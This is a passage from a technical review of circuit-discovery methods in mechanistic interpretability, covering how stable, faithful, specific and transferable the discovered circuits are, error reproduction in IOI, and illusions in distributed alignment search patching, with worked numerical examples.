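Bootstrapping changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes of meaning, while individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise. But two new datasets also differ by sampling noise, in theory by about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. Something else, such as the size of the datasets, probably contributes to the gap. The paraphrase row also averages over different tasks from the other two rows, because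 it leaves out subject-verb agreement, which had no paraphrases.

Overlap also drops sharply when small circuits differ by even one edge. Several of the IOI circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama had only six or seven edges. If two seven-edge circuits differ in a single edge, they share six of eight distinct edges, an overlap of 0.75. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples, so an average of 0.75 would fall short. They acknowledge that treating all edges equally could hide a stable core among edges that vary from sample to sample. Reporting how often each edge appears across the samples would show whether such a core exists.

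### Reducing the variation with better scores

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method. Wu and colleagues took about 10,000 prompts for each of the same three tasks and drew four subsets of 1,000. They found a circuit from each subset and computed the overlap for all six pairs, keeping templates separate. They did this with EAP-IG and their own method, CEAP, in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models.

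EAP-IG and CEAP both move the model's input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. At each step they compute a gradient, which measures how much the output would change per unit of change in an edge's activation. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the activation's change during that step and adds the results. The example below, adapted from Wu and colleagues' proof, shows why this difference matters. In it, two edges contribute separately to the output.

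| | Change in activation at each step | Gradient at each step | True contribution | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Edge B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Edge A's activation changes most during the second step, when it has no influence on the output. EAP-IG does not account for this timing and ranks A above B. CEAP ranks B above A, and Wu and colleagues prove that it always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate contributions.

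In Wu and colleagues' experiments, CEAP circuits overlapped with one another more than EAP-IG circuits did, or about as much, depending on the model, task and template. So better scores remove some of the variation but by no means all of it. A method that always returned the same circuit would have perfect overlap, so they also checked faithfulness, where CEAP had no consistent advantage. They attribute CEAP's greater stability to EAP-IG being a noisier version of it. That is plausible, but their theorem concerns whether the ranking is right, and a method can produce the same wrong ranking on every sample.

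### Very poor scores on single prompts

A circuit can also be faithful on average and score terribly on some prompts, as Miller and colleagues found for IOI. One might expect this from averaging, since a circuit chosen for all the prompts will suit some better than others. Wu and colleagues ruled that out as the main cause by finding a separate circuit for every prompt. The scores still varied enormously. They measured unfaithfulness:

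unfaithfulness = |circuit's effect − model's effect| / |model's effect|

Unfaithfulness was low for most prompts from one agreement template, but it was about 20 for one prompt. For that prompt, it also varied widely as the circuit grew. It was 0.267 with 31 edges but reached about 80 with more. Low unfaithfulness on one prompt can therefore be a coincidence.

The very poor scores mostly occurred where the model's own effect was close to zero. Two invented prompts show what happens:

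| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's effect | 0.500 | 0.005 |
| Circuit's effect | 0.350 | 0.105 |
| Gap between them | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.3 | 20 |

The circuit is closer to the model on prompt 2 but scores far worse there. In the real data, prompts with smaller model effects tended to have higher unfaithfulness but smaller gaps. This pattern generally held across templates, though it was less regular for the greater-than template.

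Division by a small number is only part of the explanation. When the model's effect was small, the edge scores were also spread more evenly, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges captured a smaller share of the total. The circuit does describe the model's behaviour less completely on these prompts, but the model shows little of that behaviour in the first place.

Wu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the effects over all prompts before dividing. This prevents a few tiny denominators from dominating the result, but errors in opposite directions can still cancel. In the earlier example, a circuit with logit differences of 3 and 2 scored 100% against a model with 4 and 1. Dividing the average absolute gap between the circuit and the model by the model's average effect avoids both problems, and gives that circuit an error of 40%.

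### Testing a circuit against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt (between 40% and 60% of the time).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is knocked out, the rest of the model's score on a prompt is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
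- **Minimality:** removing any edge changes the circuit's score more than removing a random, presumably useless, edge that the experimenters had added.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two circuits in transformers compiled by Tracr passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences in a small transformer passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small passed none. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

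Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit must be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, at the 5% significance level. With 100 random circuits, this means beating at least 96. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. In the other test, knocking out any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size drawn from the model's other edges. These circuits are therefore not arbitrary sets of edges, though they fall short of the ideal.

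The significance level means different things in the two groups of tests. A circuit passes an ideal test when the test detects no defect, so a small dataset makes passing easier. A circuit that outscores the model on 7 of 10 prompts passes the equivalence test, but one that outscores it on 70 of 100 fails. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also does not measure the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half would pass.

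Passing the sufficiency test is positive evidence, but the test draws random circuits while keeping the prompts fixed, so its p-value doesn't measure whether the result would hold on another sample of prompts. All the main tests also keep each circuit's original experimental set-up, and the earlier comparisons of ablations and metrics show how much results depend on that set-up.

### Certifying edges against changes in the data

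In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee about the prompts themselves. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they started with 100 prompts, deleted each with probability 0.95, and ran EAP-IG on the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times. The method certifies an edge as included if it appears in the circuit with probability above 0.90, and as excluded if it is absent with probability above 0.90. It leaves all other edges undecided and out of the circuit.

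The guarantee follows from how rarely any given prompt survives. Suppose someone replaces r of the prompts. With probability p^r, where p is the deletion probability, the random deletion removes all the replaced prompts, and the replacement makes no difference. The probability of including an edge can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. An edge that started above the threshold τ stays above one half as long as

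τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2

With τ = 0.90 and p = 0.95, replacing nine prompts leaves at least 0.90 − 0.37 = 0.53, while replacing ten could leave slightly under 0.50. So the certificate covers up to nine changes, whether replacements, additions or deletions. It holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the method estimates the probabilities from a finite number of runs.

Anani and colleagues say such edits leave the certified circuit unchanged, which is slightly more than they prove. An edge can't switch from included to excluded, but its probability could drop from 0.90 to 0.53, and it would then be undecided in a new run.

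The certified IOI circuit used 58% fewer edges than the best ordinary EAP-IG circuit, and both predicted the right name on every test prompt. For greater-than, the reduction was 75%. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses added, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. That improvement is weak evidence because, with 100 test prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points. Anani and colleagues also reported the most accurate of nine combinations of τ and p for each test set, which creates the same selection problem as picking the largest of 144 heads.

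Some certificates cover as many as 59 changes to the 100 prompts, but they require a deletion probability of 0.99. Each run then uses one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs would use none, so the result depends partly on how the software handles an empty dataset. Even at lower deletion probabilities, a certificate shows only that EAP-IG reliably selects an edge from small samples of these prompts. EAP-IG could be reliably wrong about the edge, and replacing all 100 prompts with another template would be well outside the guarantee.

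### Many prompts from one template

None of these methods can use prompts from one template to show what happens on another. With several templates, the effect for prompt i in template t is

effect = μ + (deviation of template t) + (deviation of prompt i within it)

Suppose the template deviations have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the prompt deviations 0.1. A researcher who averages 1,000 prompts from one template would get a standard error of 0.1/√1000, or about 0.003. That is correct for the template, but the standard error for estimating μ for the whole task is about 0.2, more than sixty times as large, because adding prompts from the same template doesn't reduce that template's deviation. Using 20 templates with five prompts each reduces the standard error to 0.046 with a tenth as many prompts.

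Bootstrapping the 1,000 prompts would not show how much the result varies between templates, since every prompt comes from the same one. With several templates, researchers can resample whole templates instead, so that the spread includes the differences between them. This still assumes that the templates are a fair sample of the ways people express the task, which is hard to check because researchers usually write the templates themselves.

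## Tests of transfer, specificity and errors

More prompts and better sampling make it clearer which edges a search will select, but they don't show what those edges do. Some researchers therefore test behaviour by running a circuit on a different kind of input, removing it while the model does another task, or checking whether it makes the same mistakes as the model.

### Copying rare and common words

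In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether Pythia models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. The model reads five unrelated words, then a sixth, then ten more as a distraction, and finally the first five again. It should continue with the sixth. The rule is the same for any words, so the team could use words that were rarer or more common in the training data without changing the task.

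They used four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed the bands. With three datasets per condition and five models, this gave 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that ablates edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output distribution. They then ran each circuit on words from the other conditions while resample-ablating every edge outside the circuit.

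| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. But the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. Without this transfer result, a reader could conclude from the overlap that the models have partly separate mechanisms for rare words.

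In the models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to keep at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges that appeared in all five kept less, and only 14% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. So most of what the task needs is in most of the circuits, but any one search leaves some of it out. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that many edges can substitute for one another, and that small differences between datasets determine which ones ACDC keeps. Consistent with this, EAP-IG ranked the edges unique to one condition near or beyond the cut-off for a circuit of that size, and the edges common to all five well inside it.

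Their main test of specialisation starts from the edges common to all five conditions and adds the edges specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy on that band by 75.6 percentage points and on the others by an average of 73.3 points. They conclude that the band-specific edges help every band about equally. But they report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 75.6 points. In all five models, the gain matches the whole difference in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit. They therefore probably added every edge in the band's circuit that was not common to all five conditions, including edges shared with two or three other conditions. If so, the test is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but provides little evidence about the edges found in only one band's circuit.

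Transfer was also asymmetric, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands. Circuits found on the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones, compared with an average of about 83% for the rarer bands' own circuits. The rare-word circuits are larger and do at least as well as the common-word circuits on common words, so the common-word circuits seem to be less complete rather than different in kind. They still can't fully replace the rare-word circuits, so here too, transfer in one direction did not guarantee transfer in the other.

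### How small a difference the test could detect

Finding no specialisation means little unless the test could have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that 15 comparisons per model gave them an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. This estimate assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true. The team detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in every model.

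They attribute this small advantage to resample ablation because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation. That is weak evidence, since zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was larger, about 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. Modest specialisation therefore remains possible.

To check that the method could detect a large difference, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, a separate ablation test confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers, while the memorised answers depended on the MLP blocks there. The team then searched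 these six models for circuits in the usual way. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This positive control shows that the method can distinguish mechanisms that use different kinds of component, but not that it can distinguish mechanisms that share most of their parts. In IOI, for example, both name orders seem to use name mover head 9.9. If rare and common words did need different processing, mechanisms with this kind of overlap seem more likely than two separate ones.

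In another test, the team replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in a different band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time. This worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. Patching it there would transfer the answer however the model had computed it, so the result is better evidence of how the model represents the answer than of how it finds it.

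A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The circuits' own-band advantage ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 points and was significant only in the 410-million-parameter model.

### Edges and whole components

Whether a circuit seems to work can depend on which parts of the model the experimenter leaves intact. Suppose an attention head has edges to 200 later components, and three of those edges are in the circuit. Edge-level evaluation ablates the other 197, while source-level evaluation leaves all 200 intact because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

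Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level evaluation on the edges shared by all five conditions. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, these edges gave an accuracy of about 12% under edge-level evaluation and about 97% under source-level evaluation, a gap of 85 points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. The 85-point gap applies to this deliberately incomplete set of edges. The full circuits in the same model averaged 88% under edge-level evaluation, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points.

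The direction of the effect also varies. Miller and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit scored higher when they ablated edges than when they ablated heads. Still, patching the whole head in the example could not justify a circuit diagram that shows only three of its 200 connections.

### Damage to other tasks

If a model uses a component specifically for addition, removing that component should hurt addition more than other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge.

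For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of its prompts. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient in attribution patching with another signal passed backwards through the network.

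They measured specificity like this:

specificity gap for task A = accuracy lost on A after ablating A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A after ablating each of the other five circuits

For example, if ablating the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is 1 point. A second measure, consistency, is the share of a single prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers.

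| | Specificity gap, in points | Consistency (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. Ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, so the components do matter, but they seem to matter for tasks in general.

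In the neuron-level circuits, by contrast, ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did, but most of the neurons that mattered for one prompt didn't recur across its other prompts. IOI was an exception to this specificity, since ablating its own neuron-level circuit left its accuracy unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in activation space that a separate network learns, each meant to have one meaning. These circuits were about as specific as the neuron-level ones and only slightly more consistent.

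The lack of specificity comes largely from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token, and the other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task. The published IOI circuit includes no MLP blocks, so it could be more specific than these circuits.

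Ablating several MLP blocks at once may also leave a model able to do very little. The gap would then be close to zero even if each circuit included some specialised components. Li and Subramani got the same overall result with mean ablation, which is usually less destructive but doesn't entirely remove the problem.

They partly addressed it by ablating only the components that were in one task's circuit and not in another's. For addition, this removed 95% of accuracy on that task but only 25% on the others. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. So a task-specific set of components can exist at this level, but these experiments found one for only one of the six tasks.

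The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. Finding a familiar set of components for a new task might therefore reflect EAP-IG's bias toward those components as much as a shared mechanism.

A non-specific component can still play a part in a behaviour. An MLP block that every task needs is part of how the model does each one. But saying that the block "does IOI" would be misleading, and patching it on IOI prompts alone can't show that other tasks need it too. Patching the same block on an unrelated task is an easy control that would catch the most obvious cases.

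### Worst cases and wrong answers

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which the published circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstring completion differed most from the full model, measured by the KL divergence between their output distributions under resample ablation. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the model even on some ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

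An imperfect circuit will usually look bad on the worst prompt in a large set. Such a result is therefore a weaker objection to using the circuit as a summary of typical behaviour than to relying on it where a single failure would matter. The test used resample ablation, so some of the divergence may also be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, studied a group of prompts that the model itself defines, namely those it gets wrong. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The team ran four circuits on all 884 of these prompts and on 10,000 that the model got right. The table gives the share of each group on which the circuit chose the same name as the model. (The first column of figures is calculated from the reported differences.)

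| Circuit | Model right, mean ablation | Model wrong, mean ablation | Model right, resample ablation | Model wrong, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to remove. Like ACDC and EAP-IG, it searched for circuits that matched the model's whole output distribution, whether the model's answers were right or wrong, so none of the searches was designed to favour correct answers.

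Under mean ablation, the published circuit failed to reproduce about 85% of the model's mistakes. It gave the right answer in those cases, since there are only two names to choose from. An average over all prompts would hardly show this, because the mistakes are so rare. The published circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, while a "circuit" that always gave the right answer would agree with the model on 99.1% and explain none of the errors.

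Circuits may reproduce errors less well than correct answers because the model makes most of its errors by small margins. If the model prefers "John" by a logit difference of only 0.1, almost any ablation could change its answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by a similar margin. For IOI, every circuit still reproduced correct answers better than errors. For ARC, the small margins sometimes explained the whole gap. On ARC Challenge in Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of all the model's correct answers but on only 46.7% of those chosen by a similar margin to the errors. It agreed on 54.9% of the errors, more than on the comparable correct answers.

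Results on other tasks also varied. On docstring completion, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers under mean ablation. Where a circuit reproduces fewer of the errors than of the correct answers, a shortage of errors during the search can't fully explain the gap. On ARC Challenge, Gemma-2 2B made errors on 38.4% of the prompts used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the errors. On IOI, making errors count for half of the total in an ACDC search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

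### What the published IOI circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads that would restore the missing errors when added to the published IOI circuit. They allowed each head to operate only at particular positions, such as the object word or the first mention of a name. The best extension added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, it raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

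Random extensions with the same structure, which control for the effect of adding more parts, reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, by enough to cause the same loss on correct answers, reproduced 20%. The extension therefore seems to contain information about which prompts the model will get wrong.

The team traced part of this information to the object in the sentence. For 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced, they replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what those heads would have read from "snack". For example, this removes the influence of "bone" in a sentence with "gave a bone to" and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When the team repeated the replacement but kept the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those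 107 corrections disappeared. The object word therefore seems to affect how strongly the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name.

The published algorithm involves only the names, their positions and which one is repeated, so it gives no reason to expect that "bone" could matter. Patching on prompts that keep the object fixed would not reveal its effect either. The extension still misses a quarter of the errors, and reproducing an error does not prove that a circuit produces it in the same way as the model. Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction necessary but not sufficient. That seems right for a circuit meant to explain why the model chooses one name over another, but error reproduction is less clearly necessary for a circuit meant only to explain how the model succeeds.

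### Whether different circuits are interchangeable

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their structurally different circuits do the same computation, and that a search picks one of a set of equivalent circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes this for IOI, using the 7,561 analyses of GPT-2 small that combined different ablations, metrics and other choices. Mahale argues that equivalent circuits should be right and wrong on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on average, but Mahale attributes almost all of this agreement to chance.

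Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of prompts and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Agreement of 82% therefore gives a kappa of 0, 91% gives 0.5, and complete agreement gives 1. In Mahale's study, kappa was 0.015.

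The two studies differ in several ways that could produce opposite conclusions:

| | Copying | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and dataset | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Typical circuit size | About 390 to 3,980 edges | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Test of equivalence | Average accuracy on other bands | Right and wrong on the same prompts |

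The last row probably matters most. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts pass the first test even if they never fail on the same prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues also calculated kappa, and by that measure their own circuits were far from identical, with values of 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands and near zero for circuits from the same band. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that two circuits use different mechanisms, unless running the same search twice on the same kind of words also finds two mechanisms.

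Oddly, circuits from the same band agreed less than circuits from different bands. The same-band pairs come from different datasets with different test prompts, so the calculation may have compared the circuits' outputs on different prompts. Kappa would then be near zero however the circuits behaved.

The IOI figure may have the same problem. Mahale used two prompt variants and five random seeds, which determined the prompts, but does not say whether the comparison was limited to circuits tested on the same prompts. In a balanced design, only about one pair in ten would share both the seed and the variant. If kappa were 0.15 for those pairs and zero for the rest, the average would be 0.015, the figure reported, though that match could easily be a coincidence. Recalculating kappa for pairs with the same seed and prompt variant would settle the question.

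Some of the IOI circuits also performed too poorly to be informative. A third of them had only 10 edges, and average accuracy at the least accurate size was 51%, about chance for a choice between two names. Circuits performing at chance shouldn't be expected to agree. But kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, including sizes where the circuits were accurate, so small circuits can't explain all of the low agreement.

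Changing the analysis method is also a harder test than changing the wording. In the copying study, ACDC circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges kept only 2–15%. The two methods' circuits are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same task and model. The claim of equivalence applies only to circuits that the same method finds and that all work reasonably well, which is narrower than "many circuits, one mechanism" suggests.

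Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that whether two circuits have similar structures depends on how the circuits and their overlap are defined. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They then compared circuits from an ordinary model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was small when measured by groups of connections, sometimes close to what random selection would give, but much larger when measured by the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each circuit.

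Much of the higher figure depended on how the software chose among heads with equal scores. When Sheng and Fu randomised that choice, the overlap fell sharply. In an extreme case, suppose the same 100 heads are tied in both models. Always taking the first ten on the list would give perfect overlap, while choosing ten at random in each model would give only one shared head on average.

They recommend stating which kind of circuit a study reports, how it found the circuit, and how it compared circuits. The copying and IOI studies differ on at least the last two, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The copying circuits are interchangeable in average accuracy on similar prompts, but neither study shows that its circuits are interchangeable on individual prompts.

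Structural differences can still matter. Sheng and Fu studied proofs that need one rule and proofs that combine several. They identified components that were in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Ablating these components in a sparse model lowered accuracy on combined proofs but largely preserved it on single-rule ones. This links a difference between circuits to a difference in what the model can do, which an overlap score or a kappa does not.

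For copying, the equivalent question is whether the model contains several independent routes to the answer or one broad route that each search samples differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results fit either possibility, and that distinguishing the two would require ablating several circuits in the same model.

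## Patching a direction inside an activation

The experiments so far replaced a component's whole activation or cut whole connections. An activation usually carries several pieces of information. For example, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small write both the repeated name's identity and its position, so patching one head replaces both. To test a claim about position alone, an experiment must replace only the part of the activation that carries position.

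Many researchers expect that part to be a direction. An activation of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and there is a good deal of evidence that models represent many properties as directions in this space rather than as single neurons. Patching a direction changes the activation along that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. If v is a vector of length one, then

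patched = corrupted + (v · clean − v · corrupted) v

A subspace patch does the same for several directions at once.

### How distributed alignment search works

Researchers can't test every direction one by one, as they can with heads. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by training. DAS starts with a random direction and patches it on many prompt pairs. As in causal abstraction, a hypothesised algorithm determines the answer the model should give after each patch. Gradient descent then adjusts the direction to make those answers more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers test the trained direction on new pairs, usually by measuring interchange intervention accuracy. In the original method, researchers choose the number of dimensions,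 but Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it during training.

A perfect score can still leave it unclear what a subspace represents. In one of the two original experiments, DAS perfectly aligned part of a network with a variable for whether one word entails another, but that representation turned out to consist of representations of the individual words.

### A direction the model doesn't use

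DAS looks for a direction that changes the output when patched, whether or not the model normally uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how patching an unused direction can have this effect. A patch works only if the clean and corrupted activations differ along the direction and the output responds to changes along it. A direction can meet these conditions by combining two unrelated parts: a disconnected part, which varies with the prompt but doesn't affect anything later in the network, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.

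In a small example adapted from their toy network, a component computes two numbers, h1 and h2, and a third number, h3, reaches the output by a route that bypasses the component. The logit difference is 2 × h2 + h3, so h1 has no influence on it.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 2 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Corrupted run | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The network gets its answer entirely from h3. We now patch the component along v = (1, 1)/√2. The clean activation (2, 0) has a projection of √2 on v, and the corrupted activation (−2, 0) has −√2. The patch therefore adds 2√2 × v = (2, 2) to (−2, 0), which gives (0, 2). The logit difference becomes 2 × 2 − 2 = +2, its clean value.

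| What is patched | Component after the patch | Logit difference | Effect restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected direction (1, 0) | (2, 0) | −2 | 0% |
| Dormant direction (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0% |
| Their sum, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 2) | +2 | 100% |
| Their difference, (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −2) | −6 | −100% |
| The whole component | (2, 0) | −2 | 0% |

Patching along either part alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum takes the difference in h1 between the two prompts and adds half of it to h2, which is zero on both prompts without the patch. The patch therefore creates a pathway through the component that the network was not using.

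The last two rows also fit another description, which Makelov and colleagues also discuss. Perhaps the component contains two directions that both carry the signal and have opposite effects that normally cancel, and the patch separates them. The arithmetic is the same under both descriptions.

This can easily happen in MLP blocks. The block in each layer of GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden numbers, which a matrix converts into the 768 that the block adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore cannot affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues expect such a direction to exist in nearly every MLP block that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream, even if the block contributes nothing to the task.

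### Name order and facts

Makelov and colleagues tested this on IOI with pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. A successful patch reverses the position signal and makes the model prefer the repeated name. They trained one DAS direction in the hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP block and another in the residual stream just after it, both at the final token. Both sites are between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that MLP block. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

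In the table, a fall of 100% means that the average logit difference has reached zero.

| What is patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
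| Residual stream direction, connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream direction, disconnected part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP activation slightly helps the right answer. Without its disconnected part, the direction loses most of its effect. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect in the same test. (No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so the team used the part that the three name movers' queries ignore.)

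Other evidence favours the residual stream direction. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. In the MLP block, by contrast, the team found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, which cannot have learned anything about names.

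A factual recall experiment in GPT-2 XL used pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A separate direction in an MLP activation was trained for each pair, and patching it could make the model give the other landmark's city. The effect disappeared when only the connected part of the direction was patched, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. A related intervention, built to imitate edits to the model's weights, scored below 0.001 without its disconnected part, on a scale where 1 is complete success.

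Based on these experiments, they recommend patching only the connected part of a direction, comparing how strongly the prompts differ along each part, and patching the whole component. They also recommend finding which components write to the direction and read from it, and working in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a position goes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) addresses the concern partly by patching the residual stream and partly by choosing subspaces for their independence from one another rather than for their effect on the output.

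### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such a direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that a model's activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a disconnected part.

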